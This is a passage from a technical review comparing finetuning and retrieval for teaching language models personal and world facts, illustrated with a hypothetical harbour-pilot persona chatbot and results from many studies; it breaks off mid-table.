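The same reasoning that explains why a training step affects similar inputs can explain this result. Suppose the model represents each subject by a vector k and each possible answer by a vector u. To a first approximation, learning a new fact changes the score of answer y for an old subject by

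η × [ u_y · (u_new − ū) ] × ( k_new · k_old )

where η is the learning rate, u_new belongs to the new fact's answer, and ū is the average answer vector, weighted by the model's current predictions. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan, in proportion to the similarity between Bergadena and Milan. One such push rarely matters, but thousands can add up until a wrong country overtakes Italy. MaybeKnown facts are probably more vulnerable because their correct answers have a smaller lead.

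The experiment is good evidence that lack of space did not cause the forgetting, but it provides little evidence about what happens when a model is nearly full. Specifying one of about 200 countries takes 7.6 bits, so a million such facts take 7.6 million bits. At two bits per weight, a model with 1.5 billion weights could store 3 billion bits.

A general habit of guessing also can't explain why the random identifiers did so little harm. But the graded results do not fully rule out that a model learns to guess only when a subject looks like a name. Kaplan and colleagues also tested only one kind of fact here, whereas Gekhman and colleagues argued for a habit because errors spread to other kinds. Errors may also spread through similar wording. When Dang and colleagues trained a model on new facts in one reasoning task, accuracy fell by 17 to 19 points on variants with similar wording and by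 6 or 7 points on variants with different wording. Whether the variants had the same meaning mattered much less.

### Where the forgetting happens, and whether it lasts

The evidence is mixed on which part of the model is responsible. Dang and colleagues, like Ghosal and colleagues, point to attention. But when Zucchet and colleagues finetuned their biography model on new people, its attention patterns hardly changed while its recall of the original people collapsed. They saw similar behaviour in a small network without attention, so they attribute the forgetting to the feed-forward layers. Kaplan and colleagues' table supports this, since training only the feed-forward layers caused as much forgetting as training the whole model. However, changing the feed-forward layers also changes the input to later attention layers, so attention to names could fall even if the attention weights stayed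 fixed.

Some of the lost answers may also come back. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026), Palit, Draye and colleagues trained a transformer on two groups of biographies with different sets of answers, then finetuned it on new people whose answers overlapped with only one of the sets. Recall of facts about the other group collapsed before the model had learned the new facts. It then partly recovered, although those people never reappeared in training. After that, it slowly declined.

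Palit and colleagues explain this using a smaller model. Early in finetuning, all the new facts push the model towards the same set of answers. Because the subjects have similar representations, this also shifts the old subjects in the same direction, which hides their facts without erasing them. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the shared shift interferes with correct answers, so training reverses it. Meanwhile, smaller changes to individual facts accumulate and cause the lasting decline.

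When the new answers came from both sets, recall declined slowly from the start, without a collapse or recovery. A single test during finetuning therefore can't show whether the model has lost a fact or only temporarily lost access to it.

### Essays about a real person

If the essays were about a real pilot, they would name her colleagues, boats and boatyards, and most of those names would resemble ones the model already knows. If the interference account is right, learning who repaired her rudder could disturb what the model knows about other people and harbours with similar names. The damage would probably be greatest for facts the model only half knew. Replacing the names with random identifiers might avoid this, but users would have to ask about "Person_3fa9" instead of a colleague's name.

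The model should be less likely to forget facts that the essays restate. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* followed 43 pairs of biological terms and identifiers that a model had matched correctly before finetuning. At any point in training, the model was 90% less likely to stop matching a pair correctly if the finetuning data included it. Repeating that Aberdeen is in Scotland may protect that fact, but it won't necessarily protect others. Half of Kaplan and colleagues' training examples were facts that the model already knew, but the model still forgot many of the known facts that weren't in the training data.

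The pilot's essays would probably cause less damage than these experiments did, because they contain far fewer new facts and three passes would teach the model only some of them. The risk would grow if the developer trained for longer so that the model learned the repair date. Kaplan and colleagues did not test essays, in which new and familiar facts appear in the same paragraphs, so the amount of damage is hard to predict. A developer could measure it by asking the model questions about similar people and places before and after finetuning, including questions it answers correctly only some of the time.

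## Are facts about a persona learned differently from facts about the world?

A common rule of thumb is that finetuning is good at teaching a model style but bad at teaching it facts. Zhao and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2024 finetuning guide as one source of this advice. A persona-specific fact, such as the speaker's job as a harbour pilot, is also part of the character the model plays, like her tone of voice. If models learn about their own character more easily than about the rest of the world, her profession should be easier to teach than that of a colleague whom the essays mention equally often.

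Zhao and colleagues first ran two experiments that reproduced the contrast behind the rule. In one, they took 1,500 short conversations and had the chatbot's replies rewritten in ten tones, such as formal, sarcastic and melancholic. For each tone, they finetuned a separate copy of Gemini 1.5 Pro on 500 to 700 conversations. Another model then read the ten copies' replies to the same prompt and matched 96.3% of the replies to the correct tone.

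In the other experiment, they finetuned Gemini 1.5 Pro on 259 Wikipedia articles about weather and sport in 2024, after the model's training data ended. They then asked it questions such as what heat index a town in the Philippines recorded on 28 April 2024. After 40 passes over the articles, the model answered 11% of the questions correctly.

These experiments differ in much more than whether they taught style or facts. Picking one of ten tones takes only about 3.3 bits (log₂ 10), while the articles contained hundreds of facts, many of them numbers. The tone models were also trained and tested on conversations, whereas the other model was trained on articles and tested on questions.

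### One factor at a time

To separate these differences, Zhao and colleagues finetuned nearly 700 models on about 350 datasets and gave every model six kinds of test. They varied five things:

| Factor | Variants |
|---|---|
| Subject | real entity, fictional entity, persona |
| Number of facts | 20, 200 or 4,000 |
| Content | numerical, categorical, emotional |
| Training text | questions and answers, longer conversations, articles, reasoning problems, role-play |
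| Test | direct question, casual question, question to the character, gap in an article, unfinished article, reasoning problem |

The facts were invented even when the subject was real. One real subject was Gottfried Dienst, the Swiss referee of the 1966 World Cup final, who had a fictional counterpart called Gotthard Dietrich. The researchers wrote two incompatible versions of each fact and chose one at random. One persona, Leif, was a park ranger at Yosemite. He might know over 750 miles of trails in one dataset and over 900 in another, so a model could not infer the answer from general knowledge of park rangers.

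Models learned facts about the persona they were playing roughly as well as facts about real or fictional entities.

Other factors, such as the format of the training text, mattered more. Questions and answers were usually the best training text, and articles were among the worst. Models trained on questions and answers even completed Wikipedia-style articles better than models trained on such articles. The main exception was reasoning, where training on worked problems helped most, though scores stayed low.

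Numbers were harder to learn than categories, especially from articles. The models usually produced a number of roughly the right size but not the correct one, for example 912 donors instead of 578. Zhao and colleagues found no convincing explanation for this. Accuracy also fell steadily as the number of facts rose from 20 to 4,000, even though the amount of training text grew in proportion.

The Wikipedia experiment had three disadvantages that the tone experiment did not: many facts, many numbers, and articles as training text. These differences explain the gap between 96.3% and 11% better than a general inability to learn facts does.

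The comparison between subjects is limited because the training text about personas was always role-play, in which a user asked the character questions and the model answered as that character. The experiments therefore don't show how well a model learns about its persona from essays. Essays would probably work less well than dialogue, since articles worked poorly for other subjects.

They also don't test one-off facts, since each fact received about 10,000 characters of training text. A role-play dataset for 20 facts held about 677 exchanges, or 34 per fact, and training made 100 passes over it. If each exchange stated one fact, that is about 3,400 exposures per fact. By comparison, the sentence about the pilot's rudder has 45 characters and gets three exposures.

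### Imitating people from their interviews

Vyborov, Osypenko and Sotnyk (2024), in *Exploring Fact Memorization and Style Imitation in LLMs Using QLoRA*, used material closer to the pilot's essays. They finetuned a 7-billion-weight Mistral model on about a day of interviews with Elon Musk, using QLoRA, a version of LoRA that saves memory by storing the frozen weights at lower precision. They distinguished common knowledge, persona-specific facts that recur across interviews, and one-off facts.

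GPT-3.5 compared answers from two models and judged which was closer in style to a real interview answer. The model finetuned for two passes won 393 of 676 comparisons with the original model, or 58%. A model that had made one pass over half the interviews won 386, so more text brought little improvement. In preliminary runs, four or five hours of interviews seemed to be enough to teach the style, but a model trained on so little often lost the chat format and repeated itself endlessly.

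A 58% win rate is modest, and it is less certain than 676 comparisons would suggest, because they used only 169 interview excerpts, each judged four times. The reported margin of error accounts for variation between repeated runs of the judge, but not for which excerpts were sampled.

To test factual knowledge, Vyborov and colleagues wrote 62 questions about three recent interviews. They compared the original model with one finetuned only on older interviews and with models finetuned on both older and recent interviews. GPT-3.5 listed the facts in the reference answers and checked which appeared in each model's answer. An answer gets a high F1 score only if it contains most of the reference facts and little else.

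The model finetuned on older interviews scored 11 points higher than the original. Vyborov and colleagues take this as evidence that it had memorised facts that recur in Musk's interviews, but the underlying counts suggest another explanation:

| | Reference facts matched | Statements not in the reference answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 96 | 548 |
| Finetuned on older interviews | 98 | 283 |

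The finetuned model matched almost the same number of facts. Its score rose because its answers contained about half as many extra statements, which may reflect a change of style rather than better recall.

Adding the three interviews that contained the answers raised the score by only about one point, within the margin of error. Vyborov and colleagues recommend RAG for facts that appear only once, though they expect that a model could memorise such facts with enough repetition. Their advice is plausible, but this experiment gives it little support because they did not count how often each fact appeared or test a retrieval system.

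*InterviewSim* (Li, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, found a clearer split between style and facts. The researchers collected interviews with 1,000 public figures, trained models on the older interviews and tested them on the most recent fifth. For 100 of the people, they finetuned a separate LoRA adapter for Qwen3-8B on about 1,375 questions and answers per person. They compared these adapters with the original model, given either just the person's name or the name and 100 earlier answers.

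| Qwen3-8B | Personality match | Answers contradicting known facts | Multiple-choice accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name in the prompt | 74.8% | 14.7% | 74.4% |
| Name and 100 answers in the prompt | 74.8% | 13.8% | 75.4% |
| One adapter per person | 77.8% | 16.6% | 79.0% |
| One adapter for all 1,000 people | 61.4% | 18.2% | 76.3% |

Li and colleagues conclude that finetuning captures how people communicate but not what they know. The rise in contradictions supports this, but the multiple-choice results do not, because the personal adapters scored highest on questions about facts. The adapters may have been able to recognise more correct answers but not produce them, as happened in Davidson and colleagues' experiments. The test also included events and details from recent interviews that the training interviews may never have mentioned, so a wrong answer does not always mean the model failed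 to learn something in its training data.

The factual errors seem more likely to come from too few exposures to each fact, or too little variety in how the interviews state it, than from limited model capacity. The paper blames the capacity of its model, which has 8 billion weights. But at about 85 words per answer, each person's training data held some 117,000 words. Even at 20 bits per word, that is 2.3 million bits, and a model of this size can store about 16 billion, though an adapter holds less.

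Smaller studies of conversation suggest the same thing. In *REALTALK* (2025), finetuning a model on one speaker's messages brought its emotional tone and other features of style closer to the speaker's, but the content of its replies was barely closer to what the speaker had written. This is a weak test of memory, since even a close friend could not predict most of a person's next messages. *TwinVoice* (2025) tested recall more directly and found that models imitated surface style well but were poor at remembering personal details and keeping opinions stable.

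### Why style takes fewer documents

Every sentence the pilot writes is an example of her style. If each of her 200 essays has 60 sentences, three training passes include 36,000 examples of her style but only three mentions of the repair date.

Those examples also reinforce each other. If the pilot favours short sentences and dry jokes, thousands of training steps push the weights in partly the same direction, even when the sentences are about different things, but very few of those steps help connect the rudder with the date 14 March 2019.

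A simple style also contains little information. Zhao and colleagues estimate a tone at about 5 bits, while a date within a known 20-year period takes 12.8 bits. A real person's style is more complicated than "sarcastic" or "formal", but a pretrained model can already write in many styles. Finetuning mainly has to make one of those styles more likely, whereas to teach the date it has to create a link between the rudder and the date.

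Tests of style are also easier to pass. The chatbot can show the pilot's style in any reply, and a partial imitation can still be recognisable. The date is useful in reply to only a few questions, and the model has to recall it from their wording and get it exactly right, including both the month and the day.

Repetition helps a model learn some biographical facts, just as it helps with style. Only sixty essays mention that the speaker is a pilot, but the others probably also refer to tides, tugs and berths because of her job. Those references make it easier for the model to write like a pilot, even if they don't teach it to name her profession when asked. The date of the repair has no such effect on the other essays.

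The difference between broad traits and precise details also appears without finetuning. When Li and colleagues put biographical information or interview answers in the prompt, GPT-4.1 contradicted known facts in roughly 16% to 23% of its answers about people's roles and backgrounds, but in under 3.5% of those about their motives and values. Part of this gap exists because it is easier to contradict someone's place of birth than their general outlook.

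### Predicting a person's choices

A persona model may need to predict what a person would choose or believe, as well as repeat facts in the right voice. In *From Retrieval to Weights*, Wigbels, Abusaleh and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on the web pages a person had visited would help a model make these predictions. They collected the pages using the Google search histories of 150 people in Germany and finetuned a separate adapter for each person. The base model, Qwen3-0.6B, has only 0.6 billion weights.

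The adapters did learn something specific to each person. On pages held out of training, a person's own adapter lowered the loss by 0.380 nats per token. Of that, 0.273 nats were a general gain that also helped on other people's pages. The other 0.107 nats were specific to that person's pages and made each token about 11% more probable on average.

The researchers then gave the models 36 multiple-choice questions on general knowledge that the participants had also answered, and counted how often a model preferred the participant's answer. Guessing would match 25% of the answers. The original model matched 33.7% and the personal adapters 32.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

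This comparison corrected for models' tendency to assign some answers a higher probability regardless of the question. Without the correction, the adapters appeared to raise the match from 27.1% to 32.1%. Retrieving relevant passages from the person's pages and adding them to the prompt did not improve the match, with or without an adapter.

The models had gained some knowledge but had not learned the participants' mistakes. The adapter made the correct option more probable relative to the others when a participant had answered correctly, and made the option they chose less probable when they had answered wrongly. Wigbels and colleagues suggest that people visit many pages without remembering what they read, so the adapter may contain knowledge that the person lacks. They are tentative about this because ordinary web text might improve the answers regardless of who had read it.

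The experiment shows that a model can become better at predicting a person's text without becoming better at predicting their answers. A falling loss on the pilot's held-back essays would therefore be weak evidence that the chatbot shares her knowledge or opinions. The experiment leaves open whether finetuning can store personal facts, because its questions covered general knowledge rather than the participants' lives or their own pages, and the model answered fewer questions correctly than most of the participants did.

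In *Comparing Retrieval-Augmentation and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning ...*, Salemi and Zamani (2024) compared finetuning with retrieval on seven tasks that depend on a user's habits and preferences, using FlanT5-XXL, a model with 11 billion weights. For finetuning, they trained one LoRA adapter per user on that user's documents. For retrieval, they put four of the user's documents in the prompt. Compared with no personalisation, finetuning improved results by an average of 1.07%, retrieval by 14.92%, and both together by 15.98%.

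| Task | Neither | Finetuning | Retrieval | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing which of two papers the user would cite | 50.2% | 50.6% | 67.2% | 67.1% |
| Choosing the user's tag for a film | 35.9% | 36.0% | 43.0% | 43.1% |
| Writing the user's news headline (word overlap) | 0.176 | 0.178 | 0.203 | 0.204 |
| Writing the user's email subject line (word overlap) | 0.335 | 0.343 | 0.433 | 0.437 |

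Finetuning may have done poorly on the citation task partly because the training and test formats differed. The adapters learned to write an abstract from a paper's title, but had to choose between two papers in the test. This can't explain the film task, where the formats matched and finetuning still barely helped.

The small amount of data per user is a more general explanation. Users had an average of 16 to 205 documents, depending on the task. In five of the seven tasks, finetuning helped more when users had more documents. Overall, retrieval tended to help less as the number of documents grew, perhaps because the four most useful ones are harder to find in a larger collection.

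The headline and email results are only weak evidence against the idea that finetuning is good at style, because Salemi and Zamani measured how many words a generated line shared with the user's real one. A headline can have the right tone and share few words with the original, so this measure would miss much of what finetuning might have taught. Their results are good evidence that retrieval is better for choices based on a few dozen past examples, but only indirect evidence about dates and events, since they did not ask for biographical facts.

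*Individual Turing Test* (Guo, 2026) used a richer record of one person, more than ten years of a volunteer's private messages. People who knew the volunteer tried to pick out the real reply from several candidates. Finetuning was better at imitating everyday chat, while retrieval and other methods that stored past messages outside the weights were better on opinions and preferences. None of the methods fooled the volunteer's acquaintances, though they did much better with strangers. These results agree with the interview studies, but they come from a single volunteer and may not hold for other people.

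However, preferences do not always require retrieval. Yoon, Park and colleagues (2026) found in *Bounded Personas Match Retrieval on Classification but Not Regression* that a short summary of a user's history in the prompt worked about as well as retrieval for sorting news articles, but much worse for predicting product ratings.

### Details the model never stored

When a user asks for a detail that a persona model never stored, the model often invents one. Finetuning can teach the model what kind of answer to give before it teaches the answer, which is why Zhao and colleagues' models gave wrong numbers of about the right size. Similarly, a question about the pilot's rudder might get a plausible date in her usual tone. The model may be less confident in invented details, as Zucchet and colleagues found, but users normally see only the answer, not its probability.

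The pilot's essays could encourage this. They describe what she remembers and probably contain few examples of her saying she doesn't remember something, so a model trained on them gets little practice in declining to answer. The chatbot's accurate imitation of her voice may also make an invented date more convincing, because users may assume that its facts are equally accurate.

Developers can add refusals to the training data. *MusicTwins* (Liessens Dujardin and Miao, 2026) did this for a model that imitates how particular people respond to music. Each persona was based on a person's Reddit posts and had a summary in the prompt and a searchable memory. In 168 of the 1,276 training and validation examples, the question was about something absent from the person's posts or contained a false assumption, and the correct reply was a brief refusal in the persona's voice.

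On 50 such questions about ten new personas, the share of correct refusals rose from 40% to 58%. The improvement is uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 4 points to a rise of 40. Correct refusals rose much more on the four personas used to monitor training, from 35.7% to 92.9%, but this set was even smaller.

A good persona model should decline to invent personal memories but still be able to guess how the person would react to an unfamiliar piece of music. These two goals conflicted during training. After an early stage that included refusals, the model declined correctly 85.7% of the time on the monitoring set, but it became worse at refusing when Liessens Dujardin and Miao added examples that required such guesses. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded both good guesses and correct refusals, then produced the final 92.9%.

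Refusal is probably harder for the pilot's chatbot. The *MusicTwins* model could compare a question with the summary and memories in its prompt, whereas her chatbot would have to rely on its weights alone to detect whether it has learned a date. The developer could add questions about things the essays never mention, such as her anchor chain, with the answer "I don't remember." Gekhman and colleagues' results suggest that such examples need not damage the model's existing knowledge. But if the chatbot learns to refuse whenever its confidence is low, it may also refuse to give the date of the repair, which the essays state but it has barely learned.

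## How does retrieval compare with finetuning on the same facts?

Instead of relying on the chatbot's weights for the repair date, the developer can keep the pilot's essays in a document store and put the relevant passage in the prompt when a user asks. In most direct comparisons, retrieval produced far more correct answers than finetuning on the same text. But most of those comparisons used too little varied data to show how well finetuning can work.

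### From the question to the answer

A basic retrieval system works in five steps. The first two happen once, before anyone asks a question.

1. A program splits the documents into passages.
2. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings tend to get similar vectors.
3. When a question arrives, the same embedding model turns it into a vector too.
4. A search program calculates the dot product of the question's vector with the vector of each passage and picks the K passages with the highest scores.
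5. The system places these passages before the question, and the language model answers.

*Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) used a fairly typical retrieval setup. Documents were split into 1,000-token passages, and neighbouring passages shared 300 tokens. Without an overlap, a split could fall between "The yard hauled my boat out on 14 March 2019" and "They repaired the rudder that afternoon", and neither passage alone would show when the rudder was repaired. For each question, the search returned 20 passages. A second model, the reranker, then read each passage together with the question and kept the best four. Rerankers measure relevance more accurately than a dot product but are too slow to run on the whole store of passages.

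Suppose a user asks the pilot's chatbot, "When did the yard repair your rudder?" The scores below are invented.

| Passage | Dot product with the question |
|---|---|
| The yard repairs the rudder | 0.82 |
| The yard paints the hull | 0.77 |
| A tanker loses its steering in fog | 0.61 |
| A colleague's retirement party | 0.20 |

The right passage ranks first, but only by a small margin, because the essay about the hull also mentions a yard, a boat and a date. With a slightly different question, the essay could rank first.

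Older search methods such as BM25 match words instead of vectors. BM25 ranks passages by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. *Fine Tuning vs. Retrieval Augmented Generation for Less Popular Knowledge* (Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi, 2024) compared it with DPR, which uses vectors, on the PopQA questions. BM25 ranked the right passage first for 40% of the questions and DPR for 59%.

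### Why one statement can be enough

With retrieval, the passage and the question are both in the prompt, so attention can match "rudder" in the question with "rudder" in the passage and copy the date to where the answer begins. Finetuning has to build a link to the date in the weights before the question is known, so the link must work for whatever wording a user later chooses. Varied training texts help build such a link, but a model with the passage in its prompt doesn't need one.

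*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compares finetuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on invented facts with putting the same dataset in its prompt. For very large datasets, the prompt contained only an eighth of the documents. With Berglund and colleagues' invented facts about celebrities in the prompt, the model answered almost all the reversed questions correctly. After ordinary finetuning, its accuracy was close to zero, even though it only had to rank the right name above three wrong ones.

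Putting the facts in the prompt had a smaller advantage over finetuning on comparisons between nonsense words, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and the advantage almost disappeared when the model had to work out the properties of a category from a single statement about what kind of thing it was. Finetuning also caught up when Lampinen and colleagues added rewordings, reversals and inferences that a model had written with the original data in its prompt. The weights could therefore hold the facts in a usable form, but finetuning on the original texts alone did not achieve this.

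Many of those facts appeared several times in the prompt, so the experiment did not test the effect of stating a fact once. Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing this in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*. They used Kirchenbauer and colleagues' fictional events and gave four models, with 1 to 12 billion weights, one document of about 500 words that supported the answer. Accuracy was 2–4% without the document and 53–73% with it.

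One document was enough for the models to answer most questions without any training. But they missed more than a quarter, even though the researchers had checked that GPT-4o could answer each question from that document alone.

### A formula for accuracy

A retrieval system can succeed in two ways. It can find the right passage and use it, or it can miss the passage and answer correctly anyway. Its overall accuracy is

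accuracy = h·a + (1 − h)·c

where h is the share of questions for which the search finds the right passage, a is the model's accuracy on those questions, and c is its accuracy on the rest. If h = 0.9, a = 0.95 and c = 0.05, then

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.855 + 0.005 = 0.86

A finetuned model without documents would need 86% closed-book recall to match this. When Zhao and colleagues finetuned Gemini 1.5 Pro on new Wikipedia articles, it reached 11%. With the same a and c, a retrieval system would score below 11% only if its search found the right passage for fewer than 7% of the questions.

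In this example, raising h or a by one percentage point adds 0.9 points to overall accuracy, while raising c by one point adds only 0.1.

The system gets 14% of the questions wrong, and the formula divides these errors by cause:

| What happened | Share of all questions |
|---|---|
| The search missed the passage, and the model answered wrongly | 0.1 × 0.95 = 9.5% |
| The search found the passage, but the model misread it | 0.9 × 0.05 = 4.5% |

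The first row includes searches that miss the right passage. These usually return wrong passages instead of nothing, and the model may follow them. According to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), the model will "faithfully quote the wrong passage". In the pilot's case, the model might give the date the yard painted the hull as the date it repaired her rudder.

For this reason, a developer should measure c with the wrong passages in the prompt. This makes little difference for the repair date, because the model could hardly have answered without the essay. It can matter more for common knowledge, because a model that knows Aberdeen's river might change a correct answer after reading an essay about a different harbour. Mallen and colleagues, who created PopQA, found that retrieval could lower accuracy on questions about popular subjects.

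Soudani and colleagues' results allow a rough check of the formula. Llama 3 8B answered 81.3% of PopQA questions correctly when given the right passage for each, and 32.5% without documents. The predictions below use 81.3% for a, 32.5% for c, and DPR's success rate for h.

| Passages in the prompt | Right passage among them | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.4% | 61.5% | 61.5% |
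| 3 | 80.9% | 72.0% | 66.7% |
| 5 | 87.6% | 75.2% | 67.9% |

Retrieving more passages makes the search more likely to include the right one, but accuracy rises by less than predicted. The extra passages must therefore have made the model worse at using the right one or more likely to follow a wrong one. Soudani and colleagues also attribute this to the added noise.

The exact match for one passage is partly luck. For Mistral 7B, the formula predicts 56.4%, but the measured accuracy was 60.1%. Soudani and colleagues counted only the opening summary of the relevant Wikipedia page as the right passage. Other paragraphs sometimes contained the answer too, so their figures for h are probably too low.

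### New events

Ovadia, Brief and colleagues at Microsoft (2024) made an early direct comparison in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*. They collected Wikipedia text about events in the United States between August and November 2023, after their models' training data ended. GPT-4 wrote 910 multiple-choice questions about the text, and the researchers checked them by hand. They tested three models with 7 billion weights and finetuned them by continued pretraining. In one version, they added ten GPT-4 paraphrases of every passage.

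| | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Orca 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.1% | 35.3% | 45.6% |
| Finetuned on the text | 50.4% | 21.9% | 51.1% |
| Finetuned with paraphrases | 58.8% | 39.2% | 56.6% |
| Original model with retrieval | 87.5% | 58.5% | 87.6% |

Guessing would score 25%, so the original models could already work out some of the answers. Finetuning with paraphrases produced about a quarter of the improvement that retrieval did for Mistral and Orca, and a sixth for Llama.

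This was not a fair test of what finetuning can achieve. Accuracy rose with each increase in the number of paraphrases, which suggests that ten were too few. Training made at most five passes over the data, so each fact appeared at most about 50 times. The paraphrases may also not have varied much. The researchers told GPT-4 to keep roughly the original length, and in one example in the paper, two of the three paraphrases are identical. The researchers also left out training on questions, which Allen-Zhu and Li found very useful. Some of the finetuned models' errors could also be failures to recall facts they had learned, like those that Jang and colleagues found.

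The test also suited retrieval unusually well. GPT-4 wrote each question from a single passage in the store, so one successful search was enough to answer it. The comparison is still useful to developers who plan to finetune on documents as they are, because the second row measures that case.

Ovadia and colleagues also tested the models on five MMLU subjects, including anatomy and prehistory, that their pretraining data probably covered. Retrieval beat finetuning alone in 28 of 30 comparisons, although the paper reports that it always did. Both exceptions involved Llama 2. The gains from retrieval were much smaller than on new events.

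### Less popular subjects

Soudani and colleagues compared retrieval with finetuning on facts that appeared rarely, if at all, in pretraining. They tested 12 models with 80 million to 11 billion weights on three sets of 14,000 to 17,300 questions about people, places and works. To make the training data, another language model read the summary at the top of each relevant Wikipedia page, listed as many possible answers as it could and wrote a question for each. The researchers then finetuned the models on these questions with QLoRA.

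The table gives accuracy on PopQA. In the last column, the researchers skipped the search and supplied the right page's summary.

| | Original model | Finetuned | Retrieval with DPR | Right summary supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StableLM2, 1.6 billion weights | 17.0% | 21.8% | 55.7% | 76.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 21.5% | 30.7% | 60.1% | 80.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32.5% | 32.8% | 61.5% | 81.3% |

Retrieval beat finetuning by about 30 points, even with an imperfect search. Retrieval helped most with the least popular subjects. The search was also more accurate for those subjects, probably because fewer other documents could be mistaken for the right one.

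That is encouraging for one-off facts, which by definition have few competing statements. But the advantage may be smaller in a store of only one person's writing. The pilot's essays are all about boats and harbours, so a search for one repair can match many similar passages.

This test was fairer to finetuning in one respect, because the models were trained and tested on short questions. Still, a typical fact probably appeared in only one or two questions, because the question writer aimed to cover every fact in a summary, not to state each fact in many ways. A different question generator produced over 12 times as many question-answer pairs, but models trained on them usually did worse.

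QLoRA also limited finetuning's accuracy in small models. When the researchers trained all of StableLM2's weights on the better questions, its PopQA accuracy reached 25.7%, compared with 21.8% with QLoRA, but this was still less than half its accuracy with retrieval.

The scoring makes every column somewhat imprecise. An answer counted as correct if it contained the expected text, so "Nathanson" was marked wrong when the expected answer was "Jeff Nathanson", while a list of names was marked correct if one of them matched.

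### Questions that combine several facts

Retrieval might lose its advantage when a question depends on more than one fact, because the search has to find all of them. Yang and colleagues tested this with over 10,000 multiple-choice questions about events in 2024, each of which required combining pieces of information. The language models GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the questions. The researchers compared retrieval with finetuning on the text of the articles and with finetuning on questions and their answers.

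| | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 27.6% | 27.8% | 32.6% |
| Finetuned on article text | 32.0% | 32.9% | 39.2% |
| Original model with retrieval | 65.4% | 67.2% | 75.3% |
| Finetuned on questions | 81.3% | 83.2% | 88.4% |

The second row probably understates what training on documents can do. Yang and colleagues made 20 passes over the articles but did not paraphrase them. They also applied LoRA to only two of the matrices in each attention layer and left the feed-forward layers frozen. Kaplan and colleagues found that a smaller model learned almost no new facts when they trained only its attention layers. Yang and colleagues' training program also cut its inputs to 300 tokens, while the pieces of article text were 1,000 tokens long. If the limit applied to those pieces, more than half of the text was left out of training.

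The finetuned models in the last row had advantages over the models with retrieval, so their higher scores aren't clear evidence that finetuning works better. They were trained on DeepSeek's questions and tested on GPT-4's questions about the same passages, so some training questions may have stated the facts in the test. They also had an added output layer trained to choose among four options, whereas the models with retrieval had only three examples in the prompt.

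It is unclear how much of the 81–88% reflects knowledge of the events. A model can learn what correct options tend to look like in machine-written tests, and Kirchenbauer and colleagues saw scores rise almost as much on fictional events that the model had never trained on. Testing the finetuned models on events missing from their training questions would have helped separate knowledge of the events from skill at recognizing correct options. Finetuning the models with retrieval on the same questions would have made the comparison fairer.

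The questions were also easier for retrieval than readers might expect from the term "multi-hop". The question writers worked from one 200-token piece of text at a time, so a single 1,000-token passage would often contain everything needed. We can learn little from these results about questions whose facts are in different documents, such as how many times the pilot's boat was out of the water in 2019.

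A small pilot experiment in *CRMA* (2026) suggests that retrieval has a similar weakness with collections of personal notes. Retrieval was better for looking up stated facts and imitating style, but finetuning was better for questions that required drawing conclusions from the notes as a whole. On one collection, a finetuned TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion weights, won all ten comparisons on such questions against a retrieval system that used the much stronger Gemini 2.0 Flash. Ten comparisons are very few, but the split is plausible because the system retrieved only three passages, which can't represent a whole collection.

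*How To Train Your World Model* (2026) reports widespread agreement that retrieval works better than finetuning for less popular or specialised knowledge. The experiments support this for ordinary finetuning on a few versions of each text. They don't show how well training can work at best, and *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) and *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describe recipes with far more synthetic text that come close to retrieval's performance or aim to exceed it.

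### Retrieving text the model has already seen

Retrieval could help by supplying new information or by making information the model has already seen easier to access. To separate these effects, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, trained models with 30 million to 3 billion weights from scratch on up to 100 billion tokens of web text. They built one kind of document store from web text that a model had not seen, and another from its own training data. They then added five retrieved passages to each question in tests of science, common sense and general knowledge.

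For models with 728 million weights or more, the store of already-seen text kept 72–92% of the improvement that the store of unseen text brought. The researchers call this part the access benefit, and the remaining 8–28% the novelty premium:

gain from unseen text = access benefit + novelty premium

The premium was largest in models that had trained on little data for their size, and it generally approached zero as training continued. Much of retrieval's value therefore seems to come from easier access to facts the model has already trained on. This agrees with the evidence that models retain traces of many facts they can't turn into answers. It also means the pilot's chatbot would still benefit from retrieving her essays after being finetuned on them.

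However, a model may already have learned the facts in an unseen document from other pages, because common facts appear many times on the web. This could be one reason why the novelty premium shrank with more training. The premium might be much larger for a fact that appears in only one document.

The percentages also measure how much probability the models gave to the correct answer, not how often they answered correctly. Retrieval raised that probability most in smaller models with less training, but it raised accuracy on multiple-choice tests most in larger models with more training. On the two sets of open factual questions, Natural Questions and SimpleQA, the share of exactly correct answers hardly varied. Models this small may be unable to turn a helpful passage into an exact answer.

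Singh and colleagues also estimated how much extra pretraining would bring the same improvement as a retrieval store. Once a model had trained on more than about five tokens per weight, each token in the store replaced more than one token of further pretraining. A fairly small store, with one token for every weight in the model, typically gave 91% of the largest improvement measured.

### Repeated and varied passages in the prompt

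In training, repetition makes a fact more probable, and varied wording makes it easier to recall. Ross and colleagues tested whether either helps when the texts are in the prompt. They chose 1,900 questions that GPT-4o could answer from a single document in each of five genres: news articles, social media posts, encyclopedia entries, corporate documents and blog posts. They then gave the models up to five copies of one document, five paraphrases of it, or one document from each genre.

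| | Llama, 1 billion weights | Llama, 3 billion weights | Llama, 8 billion weights | Gemma, 12 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One document | 53.2% | 69.6% | 72.6% | 68.9% |
| Five copies of it | 52.5% | 66.3% | 72.1% | 68.2% |
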